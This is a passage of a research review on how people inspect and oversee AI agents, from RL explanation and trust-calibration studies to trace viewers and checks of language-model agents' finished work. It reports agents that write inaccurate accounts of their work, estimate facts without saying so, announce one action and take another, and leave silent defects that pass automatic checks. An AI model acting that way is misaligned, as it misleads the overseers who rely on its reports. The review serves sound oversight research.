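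U(s,a) = |r| + γ max U(s′,a′)

Here r is the reward or penalty from source c alone. The vertical bars remove the minus sign from penalties, so the network for a dangerous object gives high values near it. Because the formula assumes that the next move is the one that leads most directly to the object, the value measures how close the danger is, not whether the agent is heading for it. The program averages these values along the agent's path and along the path the viewer expected. It then describes the difference in words, for example that going down would lead past dangerous blue obstacles and that going up "feels safer".

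The 81 participants watched an agent in a small grid with a green target and several coloured shapes, some of which were dangerous. They predicted three times whether it would go up or down. The experimenters made sure the first prediction was wrong by deciding which shape was dangerous only after the participant had answered. Everyone then learned the right answer. One group also saw the new explanations, another a map of the value the agent placed on each square, and a third the average action values along the two paths. The remaining group got no explanation.

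| Explanation | People | Both later predictions right |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Average action values | 21 | 14 (67%) |
| Map of values | 19 | 12 (63%) |
| None | 20 | 11 (55%) |

The best group's advantage over the group without explanations was statistically significant, but its advantages over the other two explanation groups were not. Guessing would get both predictions right a quarter of the time. The best group beat guessing by 61 percentage points, but the group without explanations also beat guessing by about 30 points, having learned a good deal from the answers alone.

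In this study, participants' opinions matched their performance better. They rated the new explanations highest on every question except trust. Of those whose comments called an explanation useful, 89% got both predictions right. Participants saw the correct answer after every prediction, so they had some basis for judging whether the explanation had helped. The test also suited the new explanations, which named the dangerous object that participants had to identify.

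The explanations can be wrong about the agent. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the separate networks to predict the agent's actions, the predictions were right 72% of the time, and 83% of the time where at least one influence was strong. They also adapted the method to Crafter, a survival game with a longer chain of goals, and checked how closely the networks matched the agent's values, but they reported no results from people for that game.

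### Exact rules that people misread

The graphs and networks above only approximate an agent, so some of the errors may come from the display rather than the reader. A formal specification avoids this problem because it states exactly what the agent's plans must satisfy. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could check a robot team's plans using specifications written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for rules about what must hold over time.

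The task was a grid version of capture the flag. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red team. Participants saw the starting position and a specification, then decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win. Suppose a specification reads

F[0,20] (blue is at the flag) and G[0,40] (blue is not next to red)

F means "at some time in this interval", and G means "at all times in this interval". A team that reaches the flag at step 15, comes home and never goes near red satisfies the rule and wins. But a team that reaches the flag and then stands there until time runs out also satisfies the rule without winning, so the specification is invalid.

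The 62 participants each judged 30 specifications as valid, impossible to satisfy, or satisfiable by a losing plan. They averaged 13.6 right answers, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random would have given 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given about 50%.

Many people tended to answer "valid". They judged most valid specifications correctly, but misjudged most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This habit is dangerous in a safety check, which requires looking for plans that fail.

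The researchers presented the rules as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most familiar with these methods were very confident and no less confident when they were wrong. The other participants were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

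This result matters for the decision trees that copy or replace an agent, since researchers often call them readable without testing whether people can read them. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made similar claims about temporal logic, and none had asked anyone outside the research team to interpret the specifications. In a follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method, and their title, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, suggests that the specifications remained hard to interpret.

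### Why the results differ so much

| Study | What people had to answer | Guessing | Without explanation | With the best display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Up or down, right twice in a row | 25% | 55% | 86% |
| Shefin and colleagues | Which of two agents is safer? | 50% | Not tested | 84% |
| Towers and colleagues | Which of four goals does it have? | 25% | Not tested | 53% |
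| Siu and colleagues | Does this rule always lead to a win? | 33% | Not applicable | 45% (all formats) |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the displays. Even similar tests are hard to compare. Huber and colleagues found that people achieved 50% of the maximum score with altered Pac-Man images and compared this with 37% in an earlier study of heat maps, but the two studies scored the answers by different rules.

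How well people read a display seems to depend mostly on how much reasoning they need to get from it to the answer. The experiential explanations included the danger, and participants only had to remember it for the next turn. Clips of Pac-Man showed the agent pursuing its goal, but people had to distinguish that goal from things the agent did along the way. The reward forecasts and the specifications contained nearly everything needed for a correct answer, but people still did badly because they had to work out what each possible goal or plan would imply. A designer who wants people to judge whether an agent is safe should therefore show them the failing plan, if a program can find one, instead of a rule they could use to deduce it.

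Most participants in these studies were members of the public with little practice. The Pac-Man survey took a median of 14 minutes for four unfamiliar displays, and the experiential study took about 10 minutes. Towers and colleagues let people continue if they answered one of two introductory questions correctly, and did not check later whether they were paying attention. An engineer who used the same forecast chart every day might well learn to recognise all four goals. Siu and colleagues found that technical knowledge alone isn't enough, but their experts were also new to the task.

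The agents' behaviour may also have caused some of the wrong answers. Towers and colleagues trained the agents for 10 million steps and saw them make moves that didn't suit their goals. If an agent that is supposed to seek death wanders about first, a viewer who says it is trying to survive has described the clip accurately but is still marked wrong.

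## Does inspecting an agent make people's trust in it more accurate?

A viewer who reads a display correctly still has to work out how much trust the agent deserves. Some researchers expected better understanding to raise trust by itself. Madumal, Miller and colleagues tested this with an agent that played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, 2020).

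### Understanding an agent without trusting it more

In their method, a person first draws a diagram of what affects what in the game. For example, supply depots help the agent build an army, and the army destroys enemy units and buildings. While the agent trains, a program fits an equation to the effects of each action. To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the agent's goals and names the beginning and end of the chain. To explain why the agent didn't build barracks, it works out the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice and mentions only those that differ from the actual game. In one example, the difference is that the agent has one supply depot where it should have three.

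The 120 participants formed four equal groups. One saw only video of the agent, one also saw explanations from an older method, and two saw causal explanations at different levels of detail. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, earning 2 points for a right answer and 1 for "I don't know". People who saw the simpler causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16, compared with 8.53 for those who saw only video (p = 0.006). Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so people learned very little from the video alone.

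Participants also rated the agent on four five-point trust scales covering confidence, predictability, reliability and safety. The groups did not differ significantly on any of them, although the paper's abstract lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations did better. With 30 people per group, a comparison of two groups has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a smaller difference.

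Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that "perhaps our RL agent is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". The second suggestion undermines the prediction. If the agent plays badly, people who understand it should trust it less, or the same amount if their trust was already accurate. Everyone watched the same agent and rated it only at the end, so higher, lower or unchanged ratings could all have been consistent with better calibration.

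The user study in *ReShap*, which copies agents with decision trees, has the same limitation. Fifty people worked out what a tree would do in four Ms. Pac-Man states, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. *ReShap* concludes that the method preserves people's trust, but shows the ratings only in a chart. It describes people rating clips of both the original network and the tree in one passage, but only the tree in another. Even if people rated both, there was little difference in performance for their ratings to reflect, because the tree scored almost exactly as well as the network.

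The four questions may also belong to a different tree from the one printed in the paper. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree tests feature 13 first.

### Judging whether an update helped

People can only calibrate their trust if the agent's quality varies. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, varied it by letting people correct an agent and then decide whether the new version was better. The agent moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava on its way to a goal. Its score was

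4 × blue balls + 2 × green balls − 2 × red balls − 3 × lava tiles entered − 0.1 × steps

A route of 30 steps that collects two blue balls and enters one lava tile therefore scores 8 − 3 − 3 = 2. Participants knew this rule, passed a short quiz and played three practice games before they encountered the agent.

In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent on one board and marked the actions she would have chosen instead. The program then compared all her corrections so far with six policies, trained in advance with different preferences, and proposed the best match. It did not retrain the agent. A policy that matched the corrections on one board could still do badly on others, and the researchers told participants that updates could help or harm.

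The 280 participants formed four groups:

- 69 received only a notice of the update, which took effect automatically;
- 62 saw the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected;
- 76 saw both versions on a random board from a set of 18;
- 73 saw both versions on the board where their scores differed most.

People in the last three groups could accept or reject each update. Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as right if the chosen version had the higher average score across the 18 boards. People who saw the board with the largest difference did better than those who saw the same board again (p = 0.003) or a random board (p < 0.0001). All three groups saw a side-by-side demonstration, so the improvement came from the choice of board.

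The researchers also checked whether people chose the better version for the corrected board alone, where a replay of that board gave an advantage:

| Type of update | What counted as right | Right after a replay of the same board | Right after seeing the largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | The version that was better on average | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Helpful | The version that was better on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |

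Both differences are statistically significant. People who saw the replay accepted 58% of harmful updates, although the replay was accurate. In the group that received only a notice, updates improved the score on the corrected board 74% of the time but the average score only 65%. A replay can therefore show a real improvement that doesn't carry over to other boards.

The notice group made no choices, so its 65% is the share of updates that helped. Anyone who accepted every update would be right about 65% of the time but would catch none of the harmful ones.

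After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score. People who had seen the largest differences were the most likely to choose the agent. They chose it significantly more often than the random-board group (p = 0.02), but not significantly more often than the same-board group (p = 0.068) or the notice group (p = 0.078). These tests were one-sided, which means they counted only a difference in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values.

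More delegation is an improvement only if the agent plays well enough to justify it. People who had seen the largest differences ended up with better agents, averaging 9.77 points across the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the notice group. Within the largest-differences group, those who delegated also had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006), a gap that did not appear in the other groups. This is some of the best evidence that inspecting an agent can improve people's decisions about when to rely on it, as well as their understanding of it.

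It still does not show that people delegated correctly. The right choice depended on how well each participant would have played, and Solomon and colleagues did not compare participants' choices with how well they would have played. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant equal skill, people who had seen the largest differences gave the agent an average rating of 3.64, compared with 3.13 in the same-board group. On average, both groups thought they were better players than the agent, and many participants may have been right.

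Satisfaction did not track accuracy. Overall satisfaction was 4.98 after the same-board replay, 4.90 after the largest difference and 4.61 after a random board, but the ratings did not differ significantly. People rated the same-board replay significantly higher than the other two for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. The replay showed the change most directly, but it was a poor guide to whether the change was good.

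The main practical problem is that the program used the true scoring rule to find the most revealing board. It scored both versions with this rule, which also determined the right answers. A program with that rule could have averaged the scores over all 18 boards and rejected harmful updates itself. But a real user may be correcting an agent because she can't write down everything she wants in such a rule.

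Showing the board with the largest difference can also mislead. Suppose a new version gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 points on an 18th. Its average improves by 7/18, or about 0.4 points, but the display shows the one board where it does worse.

### Choosing scenes where agents disagree

A program can look for revealing scenes without a scoring rule by finding states where two agents choose different actions. Amitai and Amir developed this approach in *I Don't Think So*. The viewer sees what each agent does from that state onward. This suits comparison better than summarizing each agent separately. Two drivers that behave differently at only one junction could have nearly identical summaries, but a search for disagreements would find the junction. Amitai and Amir report that their summaries helped people identify the better agent when there was one.

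Two agents can disagree without either making a mistake. For example, one driver may prefer speed and another the right-hand lane. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a program for separating differences in preference from differences in ability. The program applies a softmax to each agent's action values and keeps the disagreements in which both agents strongly favour their own choice. It then lets each agent continue for several steps. If one agent values its outcome far more highly than the other values its own, the program treats the disagreement as a difference in ability and discards it.

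Someone who wants a driver that suits her taste would look at the disagreements that remain, while someone worried about reliability would look at the discarded ones. But the sorting depends on the agents' own estimates, so a weak agent that overrates its position could be mistaken for a capable one with unusual preferences.

Looking for disagreements between the old and new versions of an agent could also work for updates. The user would judge the results by watching them, without a written rule. Solomon and colleagues did not test this. Their boards showed large differences in score, but the biggest difference in behaviour might hardly affect the score.

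Neither approach can reveal a fault that both agents share. Two Pong agents that both follow the opponent's paddle may never disagree about it.

### When did trust follow quality?

Three more studies measured trust separately from understanding or performance. *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson's master's thesis at Washington State University, compared videos made with a modified HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to explanations built from data about how Ms. Pac-Man agents played. The 232 participants saw videos, data or both. They predicted the agents' moves, identified risks and important areas of the maze, and assessed the agents' overall abilities. People gave more correct answers with the data than with the videos, but how much they said they trusted an assessment did not directly match their performance. Trust in an assessment is closer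 to confidence than to trust in the agent, so this result mainly shows that people couldn't tell how well they had understood.

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people cooked with an agent in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players share a kitchen. One part of the agent chooses among 12 subtasks, such as placing an onion in a pot, and another part carries out the chosen one. Some participants read or heard messages about the current subtask, and others received none. The messages had no significant effect on the team's score or on ratings of trust in the agent.

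*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* describes a preregistered study in which 418 people used a classifier rather than an agent. Each participant judged 15 predictions about skin lesions, each shown with the image, a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. They rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy from 0 to 100, and filled in a general trust questionnaire before and after the task. The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

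The next table puts these results beside those from earlier sections.

| Study | Display | Task | Measure of trust | Did trust follow quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | Heat maps | Compare a flawed and a sound agent | Choice of the more robust agent | Partly: right answers rose from 11 to 18 out of 31 |
| Amir and Amir | Important clips | Compare Pac-Man agents | Choice of the better player | Yes |
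| Huber and colleagues | Important clips, with or without heat maps | Compare Pac-Man agents | Choice of player | Yes for clips; heat maps added no significant benefit |
| Huang and colleagues | Critical states | Compare two drivers | Willingness to take over; trust ratings | Yes for taking over; not significantly for ratings |
| Huber, Demmler and colleagues | Altered images | Compare Pac-Man agents | Choice of player for two goals | No significant improvement |
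| *I Don’t Think So* | Disagreements | Compare two agents | Choice of the better agent | Yes |
| Solomon and colleagues | Old and new versions where scores differ most | Judge five updates | Accepting updates; delegation | Yes for updates; partly for delegation |
| Pierson | Data, videos or both | Answer questions about two agents | Trust in an assessment | No |
| *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* | Scores and a heat map | Judge 15 classifications | Ratings of each case; questionnaire | No improvement with experience |
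| Singh and colleagues | Generated images | Diagnose failures | Questionnaire | Can't tell: trust rose, but every agent failed |
| Madumal and colleagues | Causal explanations | Predict actions | Four ratings | Can't tell: one agent, no significant change |
| *ReShap* | Decision tree | Work out the tree's action | One rating | Can't tell: no clear comparison |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | Spoken or written messages | Cook with the agent | Two-item rating | Can't tell: one agent, no significant change |

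The clear successes all come from comparing two agents or two versions of the same agent. They show that people's trust had better resolution, but not whether people trusted either agent by the right amount. Comparison doesn't guarantee success, as the study of altered Pac-Man images shows.

### Are the trust scales too crude?

Poor questionnaires probably explain some of the null results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which tested several kinds of explanation on 286 people, notes that researchers have no agreed, validated survey for judging how well agents explain themselves to untrained users. In the cooking study, the trust scale had two questions and a reliability of only 0.41, where 1 would mean that its questions agreed perfectly. Random error in a scale multiplies the standardised difference between groups by the square root of the reliability, so a real difference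 of 0.8 standard deviations would look like 0.8 × √0.41, or about 0.5. With 10 to 14 people per group, the study could reliably detect only large differences, so Fernandes and Sardinha are right to call the result inconclusive.

General questionnaires can also miss reactions to particular cases. In the skin study, each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the sets differed in how often the classifier was right. The set they saw explained 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust but only 0.2% in questionnaire scores.

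The researchers also report that the sets explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between case-by-case trust and the classifier's actual performance, and take this as a sign that people noticed differences in quality. But the figure would be high even if people noticed no differences. Suppose everyone gives a rating of 70, and the classifier is right 60% of the time in one set and 70% in another. Everyone's error is then 10 points in the first set and 0 in the second, so the set explains all the variation in error. The 6.4% is better evidence that the cases influenced people, though it doesn't show that trust moved in the right direction.

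Rating scales can't explain every failure to find an improvement, because Huber, Demmler and colleagues found none even when they measured participants' choices between agents, which could be checked as right or wrong. In the gridworld study, the largest-difference and same-board groups differed significantly in their seven-point ratings of the agent's skill (p = 0.026) but not in their delegation decisions. A single yes-or-no decision contains less information than a rating, so measuring behaviour can make a study less sensitive, even when behaviour matters more.

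### Do explanations persuade regardless of quality?

Another proposed reason is that people trust an agent more because it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation reveals. The skin study has some evidence of this. People who saw no example predictions in the introduction later gave an average trust rating of 67 out of 100, while groups that saw two examples averaged 70 to 71. The last group, which also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the classifier's prediction, averaged 73. Only the difference between 67 and 73 was significant. People may have taken the extra information as a sign of honesty or competence, which could explain why seeing the classifier's weaknesses didn't lower their trust.

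The cooking study suggests the opposite. People who heard the agent's messages rated their bond with it at 3.23 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for people who read them and 4.65 for those who received none. This result remained statistically significant after correction for testing 13 scales. The agent chose its subtask again at every moment, so it often announced one subtask and did another. One participant who had read the messages noticed this in the last two sessions and began to watch the agent's actions instead of relying on its announcements.

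Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that speech made the agent seem like a partner, and that failing to do what it had announced seemed like breaking a promise. The quality of the computer voice, which varied between browsers, may also have lowered the ratings. The result shows that explanations don't always make people think better of an agent, though a bond is not the same as trust. If people had noticed that the agent's announcements were unreliable, it was reasonable to think less of them.

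Persuasion alone should also have raised trust in the StarCraft study, but trust stayed about the same. Persuasion could explain why trust sometimes rises without good reason, as it did for Singh and colleagues' failing agents. It could explain unchanged trust only if it cancelled out a drop caused by better understanding, and none of these studies separated the two effects. Comparing three of the four groups in the gridworld study comes closest to holding persuasion constant, because all three saw a side-by-side demonstration and only the choice of board differed.

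### Would people learn from their mistakes?

People can't correct their trust if they never find out when they were wrong. Their confidence is a poor substitute for that feedback, since Towers and colleagues found that confident readings of heat maps were hardly more accurate than others. Participants in the skin study could see when the classifier gave a low reliability score or highlighted a strange area, but they never learned whether a lesion was really a melanoma, so they couldn't tell when the classifier had made a mistake. It is unsurprising, then, that seeing 15 cases did not improve their calibration.

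The evidence on this point is also weaker than it looks. The researchers tried to model how calibration changed from case to case but could not get reliable estimates. Average trust fell slightly over time, but this effect was no longer significant once they accounted for the different introductions. A fall in trust could also improve or worsen calibration, depending on where trust started.

The results are more encouraging where people got feedback. Gridworld participants could work out the score of each route they watched, and cooks could see when the agent failed to do what it had announced. But seeing outcomes isn't enough if they all come from a narrow set of situations. Over five rounds, people who watched replays of the corrected board saw the outcome of every update on that board, and they still accepted most of the harmful updates.

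Feedback could plausibly make people's trust more accurate, but none of these studies tested its effect separately by giving two groups the same display and telling only one group when its members were wrong. If feedback works mainly by revealing the agent's success rate, people might do as well with the success rate alone.

### Should measured reliability set trust?

That possibility supports a simpler approach, in which tests determine how far to trust an agent and people inspect it only to look for faults. Calibrated trust requires an estimate of how often the agent succeeds, which tests measure directly. If an agent gets through 300 independent runs without a failure, its failure rate in those conditions is probably below 1%, since an agent that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of such a record (0.99³⁰⁰). A viewer could not establish this by watching five clips. In the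 gridworld study, a program that averaged the scores over the 18 boards would have judged every update correctly by the study's standard, while people using even the best display were wrong about 27% of the harmful ones.

A measured rate, like a game score, covers only the conditions in the test. Another thousand ordinary games would have made people more certain of the wrong conclusion, without revealing that the Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle or that the CoinRun agents would run past a coin in a new place.

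Inspection can help people decide which tests to add. If a heat map is bright at the scoreboard, for example, they can test the agent with the scoreboard covered, and the result can change the measured rate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) For Increasing User Trust In Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) describes a display that brings inspection and testing closer together. It shows the agent's performance in the current game state and how well it would play in similar situations, with a written explanation of the graphs. Such estimates could help a viewer notice that an agent is leaving familiar conditions, provided that someone has also checked the estimates in unfamiliar ones.

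An inspection that finds nothing wrong is harder to interpret. Suppose 20 out of 100 agents have a serious fault that the tests missed. Viewers suspect 14 of these 20, and also 16 of the 80 sound agents. A suspected agent then has a 47% chance (14/30) of being faulty, which is a good reason to run another test. Viewers clear the other 70 agents, but 6 of those are faulty, so an agent that passes inspection still has a 9% chance of a serious fault.

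In this example, an agent that passes inspection deserves somewhat more trust, because the chance that it is faulty has fallen from 20% to 9%. But if viewers caught only 42% of the faulty agents, as the same-board group did with harmful updates, the chance would fall only to 15%. The amount of trust that passing justifies therefore depends on how often people using that display catch that kind of fault, and users of a new display seldom know this rate.

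Measuring an agent's performance also requires a definition of success. A test can count crashes or points, but a passenger may dislike how a car drives for reasons that nobody has turned into a score. She can watch two versions in situations where they act differently and choose the one she prefers, while track tests measure the crash rate.

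## What can people inspect in agents built on language models?

A passenger can judge a self-driving car only by how it drives, but an agent built on a language model also leaves a written record. Special displays may still be useful. A language model is a network that has learned to continue text. Software around the model carries out some of what it writes as actions, known as tool calls, such as opening a web page or running a program. The software then adds each result to the text so that the model can continue from there.

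The trace is the record of the whole run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes it as a sequence of observations, reasoning steps and tool calls, and compares it to the execution trace that programmers inspect when ordinary software fails. The comparison fits the tool calls and their results, which the surrounding software normally records and which show what the agent did and what came back. It fits less well for the reasoning and for the closing summary that many systems include, because the model writes these itself and can describe the work incorrectly.

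A language-model agent's trace looks readable because it can include a plan written in words. For example, the agent may write that it should sort a table by its second column, and then do so. A Pac-Man network turns four screen images into nine numbers, and people need a heat map or a fitted tree to interpret it. With a heat map, they have to infer the plan from bright patches.

### One question about baseball

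*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) examines a run that failed to answer how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 season had that season. An agent can find the answer, 519, by sorting a table of the team's batting statistics by walks and reading the at bats in the top row.

Five agents worked on the question. An Orchestrator planned the work and gave instructions to a Web Surfer, which controlled a browser, and to three others that wrote code, ran code and read files. They exchanged 71 messages and gave a wrong answer. People who read the 6,368-word log found several causes. The Orchestrator's instructions were too general and often left out the sorting, the Web Surfer misread the table, and the agents tended to fall back on a famous player from that team.

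A reader can follow most of the 71 messages one by one, but the log doesn't show which ones mattered. Epperson and colleagues' tool, AGDebugger, draws the conversation as a column of rectangles, one for each message, coloured by sender, recipient or type. Clicking on a rectangle opens the message. *Agent ATO* (2026) draws a similar timeline for coding agents, with extra rows that highlight searching, reading, writing and running code. A graph below shows how much text came from the model and how much from tools at each step. In the Yankees run, such a graph would show where a large web page came in, which is a likely place for a misreading. For simulated societies of agents, *AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) groups events into summarised behaviours that a viewer can open up, and traces the causes of each behaviour back in time.

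A timeline shows the order of the steps but not which step depended on which. The wrong number of at bats, for example, may depend on the message with the table and hardly at all on the twenty messages after it. *AgentTrails* (2026) points out that traces rarely record these dependencies, and its program reconstructs them and draws them as a graph. *TraceView* (2026) draws graphs with labelled links for agents that repair software, but notes that producing the labels is costly. Users in a preliminary study found *TraceView* useful for scanning runs, but that doesn't establish that they found the right fault.

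Finding the right step to correct is harder than noticing that something went wrong. *When to Intervene?* (2026) collects 1,259 traces, containing 1,403 errors, from agents that browse the web and edit documents. It records where each error began, where the trace first shows that the error was recognized, and whether the agent recovered by itself. In the Yankees run, the error may have begun with an instruction that left out the sorting, well before any wrong number appeared. Correcting only the number would then leave the cause in place. A person who steps in at every error, though, will sometimes interrupt an agent that was about to recover.

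### Running a step again

AGDebugger also lets people test their explanation of a failure. Before each message, it saves the state of every agent, including the browser's current URL. The user can return to a message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there. The new run appears in a column beside the old one. If the vague instruction caused the failure, adding "sort the table by walks first" should make a correct answer more likely. Recolouring the bricks in Breakout tested an interpretation of a heat map in the same way.

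Six people looked for errors in two failed runs, using AGDebugger for one and a version without editing or the overview for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions. They spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. Eight other people received a list of the known errors and had half an hour to steer one of the runs to the right answer. All of them edited messages, but only two succeeded. The eight still rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5.

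An agent can also succeed after an edit by luck, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the agents would succeed one time in five from an unedited message, someone who tries five edits that have no effect still has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of seeing at least one success, and may credit the edit. Such luck is less likely in this study because the agents failed these questions consistently, but Epperson and colleagues list how to determine whether an edit had an effect as an open problem. Running the original and edited messages ten times each would give a rough answer.

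### From one run to many

One run can't show whether an agent habitually falls back on a famous player. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) describes a tool for studying such questions in coding agents. The tool turns traces into graphs that mark the phases of the work, searches large collections of them, and lets users compare successful runs with failed ones. The *AgentTrails* program combines several runs in one graph so viewers can compare their paths.

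Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to read the traces. A user can search a collection by meaning, group the results, and turn a vague category such as "cheating" into written criteria that a model applies to each run. If she asks for the main reasons an agent fails, Transluce's *Docent Agent* queries the scores, reads failing runs and writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim. With enough runs of questions like the one about the Yankees, Docent could show how often the agents name a famous player without support from their sources.

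### Do people notice a faulty plan?

Some agents write a plan before they act, which gives people a chance to stop a mistake early. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time. Everyone worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The four groups differed in whether people could edit the plan and whether they could approve or change each action.

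Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The next table covers the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions. The study reports how often their trust matched the plan's quality, and the second column shows how often they trusted the plan, calculated from that figure.

| Task (researchers' rating of the plan, out of 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
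|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (2) | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill (3) | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair (3) | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm (5) | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights (5) | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip (5) | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 86% of the faulty plans and 87% of the sound ones, so their trust had almost no resolution. He et al. counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan with the top rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. All four groups averaged 50% or 51% on this measure. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored 50% in the group above.

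The measure is questionable because a plan's rating did not always predict the result. People who trusted the credit card plan were counted as wrong, although the agent usually paid the bill correctly. When the agent carried out the trip plan, it nearly always chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, but people who trusted that plan were counted as right. People's trust didn't follow the results either, staying between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

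Seeing the outcome corrected some of the misplaced trust. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Before the run, 89% of this group trusted the plan. Afterwards, 52% trusted the outcome, even though the exchange was incomplete.

Giving people more control did not make their trust more accurate. Their trust in the outcome was calibrated in 64% to 66% of cases in all four groups. People who could edit the plans improved the currency plan slightly but made the three sound plans worse on average. Control over individual actions helped people repair some mistakes in the trip, raising correct results from about 5% to 23%. Both kinds of control made the work more demanding.

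### Checking finished work

People more often check an agent's work after it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it instead, and only three of the six participants noticed.

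Another mistake left no sign in the agent's actions. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two people noticed. A trace records the steps that the agent took, so readers can find this error only if they think to ask where the family lives, which the agent never did. Policy summaries have the same weakness when they leave out a danger that the agent hasn't learned about.

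The second study compared three ways to summarise a trace: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a written justification of the answer with links to screenshots, and a list of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants judged whether each answer was correct or incorrect, or said they had too little information to tell. The numbers below are calculated from the published percentages.

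| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. People did worst on wrong answers when they saw the flowchart, which shows the process most prominently. But each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. The researchers also made the summaries by hand, and a program might leave out an assumption that the reader needs.

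In the third study, a new display based on the specification helped people find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but had little effect on accuracy (0.18). Among people who missed an error, those using the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those using the original display (0.85). With 12 participants these figures are rough, but they are a reason not to assume that people who check faster also check better.

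Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted the faults themselves, so they could be more certain which code was faulty. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code passed the check but contained a silent defect, such as a mistake in an unusual case. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

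Participants readily found the visible failures. They resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, and the rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who rated their programming as advanced caught 57% of the silent defects and beginners caught 17%, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

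Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking catches more defects. But people also rated their checking as more thorough in the tasks where they caught the defect. Asking people how carefully they checked may therefore be a better way to predict whether they caught the defect than asking how sure they are.

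After three tasks, everyone in the study saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Every group got this feedback, so practice, rather than the feedback, could explain the rise. Confidence hardly changed. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after such a failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (p = 0.046).

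People may check agents less outside the laboratory. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described overseeing agents mostly through spot checks and rules of thumb.

### Does the written reasoning drive the action?

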